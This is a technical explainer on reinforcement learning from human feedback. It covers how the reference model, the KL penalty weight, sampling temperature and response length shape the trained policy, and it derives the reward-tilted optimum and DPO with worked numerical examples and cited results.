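# Reference models, sampling temperature and response length in reinforcement learning from human feedback

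## How preference training uses a reference model and sampled responses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model towards responses that people rate highly. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards responses with high predicted ratings. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, describes the method as part of post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, and credits it with the success of ChatGPT. Much of the result depends on the comparisons, but some depends on which model training keeps the language model close to, how it samples the responses that it scores, and how it handles their length.

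### Language models and sampling

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of the whole response:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Seen this way, as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, the model is a policy, written $\pi$.

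Underneath, the network outputs one number per token, its logit $z_i$. The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities, and the sampling temperature $T$ enters as a divisor:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 favours tokens that were already likely, and one above 1 spreads probability towards the rest. Entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, measures the spread. It is near zero when the choice is almost deterministic and highest when all tokens are equally likely. For three tokens A, B and C with logits 2, 1 and 0:

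| Temperature | A | B | C | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.771 | 0.185 | 0.044 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 0.563 | 0.289 | 0.148 | 0.97 |

A nat is the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms. The maximum entropy for three tokens is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10 nats. By convention, a temperature of $T = 0$ means always choosing the most likely token.

Truncated sampling removes unlikely tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p = 0.95$, top-p keeps all three tokens in the example at temperature 1, but at temperature 0.7 the first two add up to 0.956, so it removes C.

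### From demonstrations to a reward model

Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a model that continues documents, which is often a poor way to answer a question. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then applies the same next-token training to example responses, usually written by people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for OpenAI's InstructGPT. Preference training usually starts from the resulting SFT model.

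Next come the preferences. In the InstructGPT project, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and every ranking breaks down into pairs with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects such choices to a numerical score $r$:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

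A reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs a single score instead of token probabilities. Its training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the collected pairs, where $r$ is the score, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. Scoring one point higher than the other response corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and scoring two points higher corresponds to 88%.

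The formula uses only differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero. The score is also a noisy estimate. The study's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and in a cross-validation test, reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside the training group with about 70% accuracy.

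### The objective and its penalty

With a reward model in hand, it might seem enough to look for the policy with the highest average score. In practice RLHF maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training prompts. The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second is the KL penalty, a charge for departing from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually a frozen copy of the SFT model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of that charge. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over prompts here, is

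$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The reference model gives each a probability of 50%, while the trained policy gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is then $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2$, or about 0.37 nats. It is zero only when the two distributions match, and it isn't symmetric, so swapping the two models in this example gives a different value, about 0.51 nats.

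Why pay the charge at all? Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave several reasons. The penalty keeps the policy within the range of text where the reward model is valid, since a score fitted to one kind of response may mean little on another. It also acts as an entropy bonus, which a rearrangement makes visible:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta H(\pi) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

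Here $H(\pi)$ is the entropy over whole responses, so the objective rewards both variety and text to which the reference model assigns high probability. In their experiments on continuing stories in a given style, labelers judged only style, so the KL penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The penalty doesn't guarantee good text at any given weight. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced an early OpenAI summarisation project with open models. Two of their runs with a one-billion-parameter model ended about 50 and 85 nats from the SFT model. Both scored well on the objective, even with the penalty included. But the policy had started joining words without spaces, and GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred its summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

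For a fixed reward $r$ and $\beta$, the exact solution to the objective is the reference distribution reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. Nobody can sample directly from this reweighted distribution at scale, so training approaches it in small steps.

### One training step

In each training step, the current policy generates a response to each prompt in a batch, one token at a time. These responses, which are sampled to be scored and learned from, are called rollouts. The reward model gives each finished rollout one score, but the KL penalty accrues at every token, because the log-ratio for a response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. In a logged example from Huang and colleagues, the end-of-text token carries a score of 4.50 and all the other tokens carry only their share of the penalty.

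The next step is to calculate the advantage, which is how much better the rollout scored than a baseline for that prompt. The two common algorithms get the baseline differently. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains another network, the value function, to predict the final reward from a partial response. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average score. If four rollouts score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the average is 3 and the advantages are −2, −1, 0 and +3. GRPO usually also divides these by the group's standard deviation.

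The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less so. To keep any one update small, both algorithms compare the new probability of a token with the probability it had when the rollout was sampled, $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) / \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, and maximise

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

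where $A_t$ is the advantage. InstructGPT used $\varepsilon = 0.2$. At that value a token with a positive advantage brings no further gain once its probability has risen by 20%. Note that $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is a recent copy of the policy and changes with every batch, whereas $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ normally stays fixed throughout.

Training needs the ratio because the distribution that produces the rollouts (the sampler) can differ from the distribution whose gradient is computed (the learner). The two can match at the first update on a fresh batch, then diverge as the learner is updated. InstructGPT training split each batch of 512 rollouts into eight parts and updated on each in turn, so by the eighth part the learner was seven updates ahead of the sampler. If a temperature or top-p rule applies only to sampling, the two distributions differ from the start.

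Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on stored pairs of responses, without a separate reward model or, in its basic form, rollouts. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model. Training with verifiable rewards still uses rollouts but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, as in mathematics or code, so its results are not evidence about human preferences.

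### Three roles of the SFT model

One SFT model often has three uses in this procedure. It provides the policy's starting weights, and a frozen copy of it is the reference for the KL penalty. It is also a source of sampled responses for the pairs that people compare and, because the policy starts as an identical copy, for the first rollouts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes using a supervised model in all three ways and also initialising the reward model from it.

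The arrangement is convenient because the penalty is exactly zero at the first step and the reward model starts by scoring the kind of text it was trained on. The objective doesn't require it, though. In a side experiment, Ouyang and colleagues measured the penalty against the pretrained GPT model instead. Stiennon and colleagues took the responses for later comparisons from a mixture of sources, including policies already trained with reinforcement learning. A DPO run can use pairs from models unrelated to the one being trained.

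"The SFT model" may refer to two different checkpoints. The InstructGPT evaluations used a supervised baseline trained for 16 passes over the demonstrations. The policies started from a different model, trained for two passes with 10% pretraining text mixed in, and reinforcement learning kept them close to that model.

### The settings of the first papers

The early OpenAI papers set the defaults that later work adopted or challenged. These early papers differ from one another more than their reputation as a single recipe suggests.

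| Work | Reference model | β | Rollout temperature | Length handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Pretrained GPT-2 (774M parameters), tuned on books for the style tasks | 0.1 for news summaries, 0.03 for Reddit summaries; adjusted during training for the style tasks | 0.7, or 0.5 for news | Score of −1 unless the text reaches a stopping point within a set window |
| Stiennon and colleagues | SFT model | 0.05 | Not listed among the PPO settings | Human-written summaries filtered to 24–48 tokens |
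| Ouyang and colleagues | SFT model with pretraining text mixed in | 0.02 | 1 | Cap of 1,000 tokens |
| Huang and colleagues | SFT model | 0.05 | 0.7 | 53 tokens; score of −1 without an end token |

The values of $\beta$ are hard to compare across rows because the rewards are on different scales. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward to a variance of 1 on samples from the original model, while the two later OpenAI projects describe only shifting the average. $\beta$ also doesn't determine how far a policy ends up from the reference model. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 for both of their main policies, but the one with 1.3 billion parameters finished 18 nats from the supervised model and the one with 6.7 billion finished 14 nats from it. Ziegler and colleagues found that changing only the random seed could lead to quite different distances. For the style tasks they therefore chose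 the distance first, 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment, and let a controller raise or lower $\beta$ by at most 2% per step to reach it. InstructGPT's value of 0.02 has some direct support, since human ratings in a sweep were best at about 0.01 to 0.02. The main version of InstructGPT also added a term to the objective that rewarded the policy for predicting pretraining text.

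Temperature is the least settled of these settings. Ziegler and colleagues divided the initial model's logits by $T$ once, before training, and used the result as the model from then on, so their sampler, learner and reference model all had the same temperature. Huang and colleagues list 0.7 as a PPO setting and write that, apart from the learning rate, their setup closely follows the 2020 project by Stiennon and colleagues. This suggests, but does not establish, that the original runs also used 0.7. Stiennon and colleagues did report a temperature sweep, but on finished models. Very low temperatures produced the best summaries, and the final human evaluations used $T = 0$. These results do not show which temperature to use when sampling during training.

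The summarisation projects mostly controlled length by setting limits in advance. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 75 tokens and required a line break between tokens 55 and 75. Huang and colleagues generated exactly 53 tokens and cut the text at the end token; they suspect the 2020 results relied on a similar rule. InstructGPT covered tasks from brainstorming to classification, so no narrow range of lengths would have suited them all, and a cap of 1,000 tokens does little to keep a response from running longer than it needs to. Even a narrow limit doesn't stop length from influencing ratings. The trained policies of Stiennon and colleagues still drifted towards the upper end of the 24–48 token band, and a statistical correction for length lowered their preference rate over the human-written summaries by about five percentage points. Later evaluations apply the same idea in the length-controlled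 win rate, which is how often a judge model picks a response after such a correction.

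## What the trained model inherits from its reference model

The exact solution to the RLHF objective is the reference distribution reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. This solution shows which properties of the reference model remain after training and how much reward it takes to change the others.

### Deriving the optimum

Take a single prompt $x$ and write the objective as a sum over all possible responses:

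$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Since $r/\beta = \log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm once $-\beta$ is outside the sum:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator don't sum to 1. Call their sum $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Dividing by it produces a proper distribution:

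$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Substituting $Z(x)\,\pi^*(y \mid x)$ for the denominator gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

$Z(x)$ depends on the reference model, the reward and β, but not on the policy being trained, so the policy can affect only the second term. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The unique maximum is therefore $\pi = \pi^*$, which the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* calls the reward-tilted reference.

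*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses the same identity to express the shortfall of any other policy as β times that policy's divergence from the target, $\pi^*$. The KL penalty instead measures divergence from the reference model.

The derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses and that training finds the maximum. A neural network guarantees neither.

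### Running the formula backwards: DPO

DPO starts from the same formula and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

So any policy can be read as the optimum for some reward, known up to a constant for each prompt. The first term on the right is the implicit reward. $Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, because it sums over every possible response, but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there it cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and taking the usual negative log-likelihood gives the DPO loss:

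$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

If the policy starts as a copy of the reference, both log-ratios start at zero, the predicted preference is 50%, and the loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 2 nats and lowers that of the rejected one by 3. At β = 0.1 the margin is 0.5, the predicted preference is 62%, and the loss falls to 0.47. To match a one-point reward difference, which gives a predicted preference of 73%, the gap between the log-ratios must reach 10 nats at β = 0.1, but only 2 nats at β = 0.5.

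DPO has the same optimum as KL-penalised reinforcement learning when the labels follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities and the data covers the possible responses. But real datasets often have only one label per pair. The loss on such a pair keeps falling however large the margin grows, so how far the policy moves from the reference model also depends on how long training lasts and how the network generalises.

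### Equal rewards leave the reference's proportions unchanged

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model strongly favours A, which earns nothing, and B and C earn the same reward.

| Response | Reward | Reference | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.240 | 0.0001 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.633 | 0.833 |
| C | 1 | 0.05 | 0.127 | 0.167 |

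At β = 0.5 the formula multiplies the probabilities of B and C by $e^2$, about 7.39, and leaves A unchanged. The three products are 0.70, 1.85 and 0.37, and dividing each by their sum gives the fourth column. At β = 0.1 the multiplier is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and A's probability falls almost to zero. But B remains five times as likely as C in both optima, as it was in the reference. If the reference probabilities of B and C were swapped, C would be five times as likely as B in both optima, with no change to the reward.

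The general rule, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write it, follows from dividing one probability by another, which removes $Z$:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

When the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the trained model has exactly the same log-odds as the reference model, whatever the value of β. Lowering β therefore doesn't make C more likely relative to B. The same holds for groups of responses. If every response that recommends tea or coffee had the same score, training would not change the ratio of tea recommendations to coffee recommendations.

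A learned reward model rarely gives exact ties, but the reference model also matters when rewards differ. For C to become as likely as B in the trained model, it needs an extra reward of $\beta \ln 5$, which is 0.80 at β = 0.5 and 0.16 at β = 0.1. Whole responses usually differ in probability by much more than a factor of five, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a response that is 50 nats less probable than another under the reference model needs one extra point of reward to become as likely.

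### Bayesian updating, mode collapse and preference collapse

Bayesian inference multiplies a prior distribution by the likelihood of new evidence and rescales the result. The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference model as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence, and training as an approximation of the posterior. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. This is true even with perfect exploration or a reward that captures human preferences perfectly, because any probability given to a lower-scoring response reduces the average reward. On their account, the penalty replaces the search for one best response with an update to a distribution, which is why a trained model can remain fluent and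 varied.

Korbak and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models, because methods outside reinforcement learning that minimise a different divergence get comparable results. They also note that their Bayesian reading doesn't predict a finding from earlier RLHF experiments, where average reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Nor, they say, does it offer much help in choosing β.

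In the Bayesian interpretation, β sets how strongly a difference in reward counts as evidence. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a one-point advantage corresponds to preference odds of $e$ to 1, about 2.7 to 1. At β = 1, the optimal policy shifts the reference model's odds by exactly that factor. At β = 0.1, the same point counts as evidence of about 22,000 to 1, and at β = 0.02, more than $10^{21}$ to 1. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes using a weak penalty as treating the observation as absolute truth, which is a lot of confidence to place in a reward model as noisy as InstructGPT's.

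GX-Chen and colleagues use the same formula to argue that, under common settings, the optimal policy itself shows mode collapse, meaning that it concentrates on a few of the many good responses. Mode collapse is often attributed to faulty optimisation. If two responses are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the optimal policy makes the higher-reward one about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. If the rewards are equal, as they are for correct answers in most training on mathematics, the optimal policy keeps whatever imbalance the reference had.

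*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, which seems to contradict GX-Chen and colleagues. It proves that if the reference gives every response some probability, the optimum does too. But a response with a probability of $10^{-43}$ will never appear in a sample. The two papers disagree about what counts as collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues use a stricter standard, that all high-reward responses should have high probability, and this is the relevant standard for anyone who uses the model.

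A small simulation tested the rule with two good responses. One had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model; the other had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula gives β ≈ 0.13 as the point where the policy switches from the first response to the second, and the trained policy did switch between 0.15 and 0.10.

Reversing the KL divergence in the penalty does not avoid the problem. GX-Chen and colleagues also solve the objective with $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ as the penalty. The optimum becomes $\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) / (\Lambda - r(y))$, where $\Lambda$ is a constant above the highest reward. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, A now keeps about 7% of the probability instead of 0.01%, so the reversed penalty suppresses lower-scoring responses less, but B is still exactly five times as likely as C.

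Their own remedy changes the reward instead. They choose as an anchor one good response that the reference model already favours, then give every other good response a bonus equal to β times the log of the ratio of the anchor's reference probability to that response's reference probability. With B as the anchor and β = 0.5, the reward for C rises from 1 to 1.80, and the optimum gives B and C 42% each. In their experiments, this increased the quality and diversity of outputs from language models and from models that generate molecules.

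In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) are concerned with fairness to people who disagree with one another. Suppose 60% of people prefer a recommendation of tea to one of coffee, the reward model captures this exactly, and β = 1. If the reference model is evenly split, the trained policy recommends tea 60% of the time. With the same preferences, it recommends tea 14% of the time if the reference favours coffee nine to one, and 93% of the time if the reference favours tea nine to one. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme version preference collapse, in which a reference probability near 0 or 1 eliminates one side's preference. This can happen even with a perfect reward model. Stopping training early reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because the target itself is skewed.

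Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses with two open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model's relative preference within a pair was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible. The reference model's preference also depends on the probabilities of exact wordings, and two long responses can express the same opinion yet differ by dozens of nats in log probability. An extreme ratio between two texts therefore isn't evidence that the policy has dropped a point of view.

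The first fix replaced the penalty for diverging from the reference model with a reward for entropy alone. In theory this matches the reward model's preferences exactly, but in practice OPT-1.3B stopped producing readable text. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the average token is, was about 2,344, against about 7 with the ordinary penalty. The version that worked uses the reference model again, as a filter for natural-sounding responses. It reduced the mismatch with the reward model, measured as a KL divergence, from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The reference model skews the preferences but also keeps the text readable, so it is hard to remove the skew without losing readability.

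### Do trained networks keep the reference's preferences?

The results so far describe an optimum. To test whether trained networks reach it, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, built a setting where they could calculate it exactly. They generated token sequences from hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes at random and each visible token gives a clue to it. The state consists of a task variable, which determines which of three classes of token earns a reward, and a nuisance variable, which affects the sequence but never the reward.

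Small four-layer transformers first learned to predict these sequences almost as well as is theoretically possible. The model then had to choose a token at certain points in the sequence, and it earned a reward of 1 if the token belonged to the right class. Each class contained two tokens with the same reward, and the pretrained model favoured one of them depending on its clues about the nuisance variable. This reproduces the situation of B and C above, except that the preference varies with the history. The reward comes from the known hidden state, so the experiments test the mathematics of the penalty and provide no evidence about human preferences.

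Li and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with KL-penalised training at nearly the same average reward, 0.693 for supervised training and 0.691 for penalised training at β = 1. The supervised examples came from a demonstrator who knew the right class and ignored the nuisance clues when choosing a token. They then swapped pairs of histories with the same task clues and different nuisance clues, and measured how much the model's choice changed. After penalised training the effect was as large as in the original model, but after supervised training it was 15% as large. The supervised model still carried the part of the nuisance information that matters for predicting the next token, even though this information affected its choices much less. A linear probe (a simple readout fitted to the network's activations) recovered it almost perfectly. When two tokens were equally good, the supervised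 model followed the demonstrator's data, while the penalised model kept the reference model's preference.

A direct test of the formula is to plot the trained model's log-odds between tied tokens against the reference model's. A slope of 1 means that training preserved the log-odds perfectly. With β at 0.04 or above, the slope was between 0.93 and 1.02 for GRPO, DPO and a version of reinforcement learning that used exact gradients. In theory, GRPO's normalisation of advantages by the group's standard deviation doesn't affect this, because tied tokens still receive the same signal.

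The preferences disappeared when β was below a threshold, which for GRPO lay between 0.003 and 0.02. The formula preserves log-odds at every positive β, so the threshold must come from training rather than from the optimum. In the analysis by Li and colleagues, the force that pulls a drifting policy back is proportional to β, so runs with a small β may need more than the 5,000 steps they had here. The threshold was also measured on a small artificial task with a reward of 0 or 1, so it doesn't provide a safe minimum β for RLHF. Li and colleagues point out, however, that published recipes for verifiable rewards have used values of 0.04, 0.001 and, more recently, 0.

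In the check on open language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base each read a long sequence of letters from the same kind of process and learned through GRPO, again with a reward for the class alone. With β at 0.3 or above, the slope returned to between 1.00 and 1.08 within 1,000 steps. At β = 0.04, it first overshot six- to ninefold. In the one run the researchers continued, it returned to the reference's value between 4,000 and 10,000 steps, which supports the idea that a weak penalty works slowly. Many training runs would stop before then. The effect has not been measured in natural text.

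### When only the starting weights carry the inheritance

Finite training may stop far from $\pi^*$. When β = 0, the formula doesn't apply, and every split between B and C earns the same maximum reward. The original model can then influence the outcome only through the starting weights and the rollouts they produce.

Unpenalised training exaggerates the reference model's preference between equally rewarded responses, even though the reward doesn't favour either one. In the three-response example, suppose each response has its own logit and training follows the exact gradient of the average reward. Each logit then changes at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage. B and C have the same advantage, but B is more probable, so its logit rises faster. By the time A has fallen to 10%, B is about 19 times as likely as C, and when A reaches 1% the ratio is about 60.

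The Qwen models did the same. Without a penalty, their log-odds between tied letters grew by a factor of ten to twenty. A tenfold increase turns a 60:40 preference into about 58:1.

In the main setting, by contrast, the small transformers' preferences sharpened briefly, then each class collapsed onto one token regardless of history. All 48 unpenalised runs in a repeat study ended in this collapse, while all 12 runs at β = 0.04 kept the reference's preferences. Before the runs, Li and colleagues predicted sharpening. They attribute the collapse to shared weights, since a change that helps with one history also shifts the choice for others, and any small asymmetry grows while the model is still learning the reward.

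Even this collapse is partly inherited. Li and colleagues ran eight random seeds for each combination of pretrained model, class and training method. In 17 of the 18 combinations, all eight seeds settled on the same token, so the starting weights largely fixed the outcome. But that token matched the pretrained model's average preference in only five of nine cases. The starting weights can therefore determine a model's final behavior without preserving its original preference. Li and colleagues contrast this with an earlier argument that policy-gradient training without a KL term still selects the best policy closest to the original. Their runs moved away from that policy, in opposite directions for the small transformers and the language models, and they can't yet explain the difference.

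### Can training reach what the reference rarely produces?

The formula multiplies reference probabilities, so a probability of zero stays zero. A language model's softmax never outputs exactly zero, however, so very low probabilities are the case that matters in practice.

Let $p$ be the total probability that the reference gives to correct answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The optimum gives correct answers a probability of

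$$p^* = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{1 - p + p\, e^{1/\beta}}$$

With $p$ at one in a million, $p^*$ is 2% at β = 0.1 and 99.8% at β = 0.05, so the optimal policy can make a nearly absent behaviour almost certain. Training may not find this optimum, however. At that $p$, 10,000 rollouts have about a 1% chance of containing a correct answer, and if all the rollouts for a prompt score zero, their GRPO advantages are zero and the reward contributes nothing to the gradient. The answers the starting policy is likely to sample therefore limit training more tightly than the penalty does. This limit can change during training, because training on easier prompts changes the same weights and may raise $p$ on harder ones.

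Researchers disagree about how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning goes beyond what the base model could already do. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compares two explanations using mathematics problems with checkable answers. The first is that training only sharpens the model's distribution, making likely responses even likelier. The second is that the task reward adds information that the model's own confidence lacks. Both fit the formula, with different rewards. For sharpening, the reward is the reference's log-probability, and the optimum is proportional to the reference raised to the power $1 + 1/\beta$. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, sharpening gives A, the worthless response, a probability of 96%, while the task reward gives B and C a combined 76%.

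Sharpening should therefore help only where the model's most probable answer is usually right. The results largely fit this prediction. On two easier test sets, searching for high-probability responses without any training improved on the base models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and sometimes rivalled reinforcement learning. On competition problems with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the same search methods did worse than ordinary sampling, and training on the task reward did best. Training to sharpen was also unstable. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score on the Math-500 test set fell from 63.5% at its best checkpoint to 19.6% at the end, partly because the most probable responses tend to be short. Training on the task reward ended at 66.9%.

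This is good evidence that the task reward matters, at least for mathematics in models of three to four billion parameters. It doesn't show that the trained models solved problems the base model could never solve. The optimal policy for a task reward is itself a reweighting of the reference model's responses, and accuracy on a single attempt can rise either because the model gained a new ability or because an existing one became more reliable.

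A more direct test gives both models many attempts at each problem and counts it as solved if any attempt succeeds, a measure called pass@k for $k$ attempts. Suppose the base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, while the trained model solves them 95% and 0.1% of the time. The trained model has the higher average score with one attempt per problem, 48% to 26%, but the base model has the higher score with 256 attempts, over 99% to about 61%.

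The formula rules out inheritance from the reference model as the cause of a reversal like this. With a correct checker and a positive β, $p^*$ is never below $p$ on any problem, so the optimum can't do worse than the reference at any number of attempts. A trained model that does worse has lost something the optimum would have kept, whether through weights shared across problems, too few rollouts or the lack of a penalty. One method tries to reduce that loss by continuing to draw samples from the initial policy during training. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li et al., 2026) reports that this method improved results on mathematics and database queries for both single and repeated attempts.

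## How closely the model should be held to its reference

Training without a KL penalty can lose things that the reference model did well. But preference training is meant to correct the reference model's faults, so the penalty can also be too strong. If its weight, β, is very large, the policy barely changes and learns almost nothing from the comparisons. The policy can drift at a very small β to responses that the reward measures poorly, and sometimes to unreadable text. No formula gives the best β, so researchers train the same model at several values to find it.

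### A sweep of β in DPO

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) did this in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* with two SFT models of about seven billion parameters, mistral-7b from the Zephyr project and tulu-2-7b from Tulu 2. Each model served as its own reference. They trained on UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 response pairs built from GPT-4's ratings. The scores below are length-controlled win rates, in percent, on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 804 instructions with answers GPT-4 wrote. The last column shows a smaller check with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

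| β | mistral-7b | tulu-2-7b | qwen2-1.5b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 4.82 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 4.75 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 5.00 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 5.89 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 4.91 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate | 5.52 |

Both 7B models did best at a β five to ten times smaller than 0.1, the value that Zephyr and Tulu 2 had used. But setting β too low did more harm than setting it too high. For mistral-7b, β = 0.1 scored about two points below the best setting, while halving β from 0.01 to 0.005 lowered the score by almost four. Tulu-2-7b scored lower at 0.01 than it had before training, and at 0.005 its output degenerated. The small model's output degenerated only at 0.001.

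Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little here, because *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2025) reports standard errors of 0.7 to 0.8 points for length-controlled scores on the same benchmark. The sweep therefore can't show whether 0.02 or 0.01 works better for mistral-7b, and the ups and downs in the last column may be noise.

A smaller β helps because DPO can then reverse the reference model's ranking of a pair while most of the loss remains. DPO's implicit reward ranks a pair correctly once training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured from the reference. The policy may still assign the rejected response a higher probability. Suppose the reference model assigns the rejected response a log-probability 20 nats higher than the preferred one. To reverse that order, the gap between the two log-ratios must exceed 20 nats,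 which at β = 0.1 corresponds to a predicted preference of 88%. By then most of the loss on that pair is gone, and little pressure remains to widen the gap. At β = 0.01 the same reversal needs a predicted preference of only 55%.

The measurements fit this account. Before training, mistral-7b gave the preferred response the higher probability in 43.5% of validation pairs. After training, the figure was 49.5% at β = 0.1, 60.5% at 0.01 and 70.4% at 0.005, while the implicit reward's accuracy rose only from 71.8% to 76.6%. The setting with the best ranking accuracy had the worst score on AlpacaEval 2, so ranking stored responses correctly doesn't guarantee that a model writes good ones.

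### Weak penalties and the end of the response

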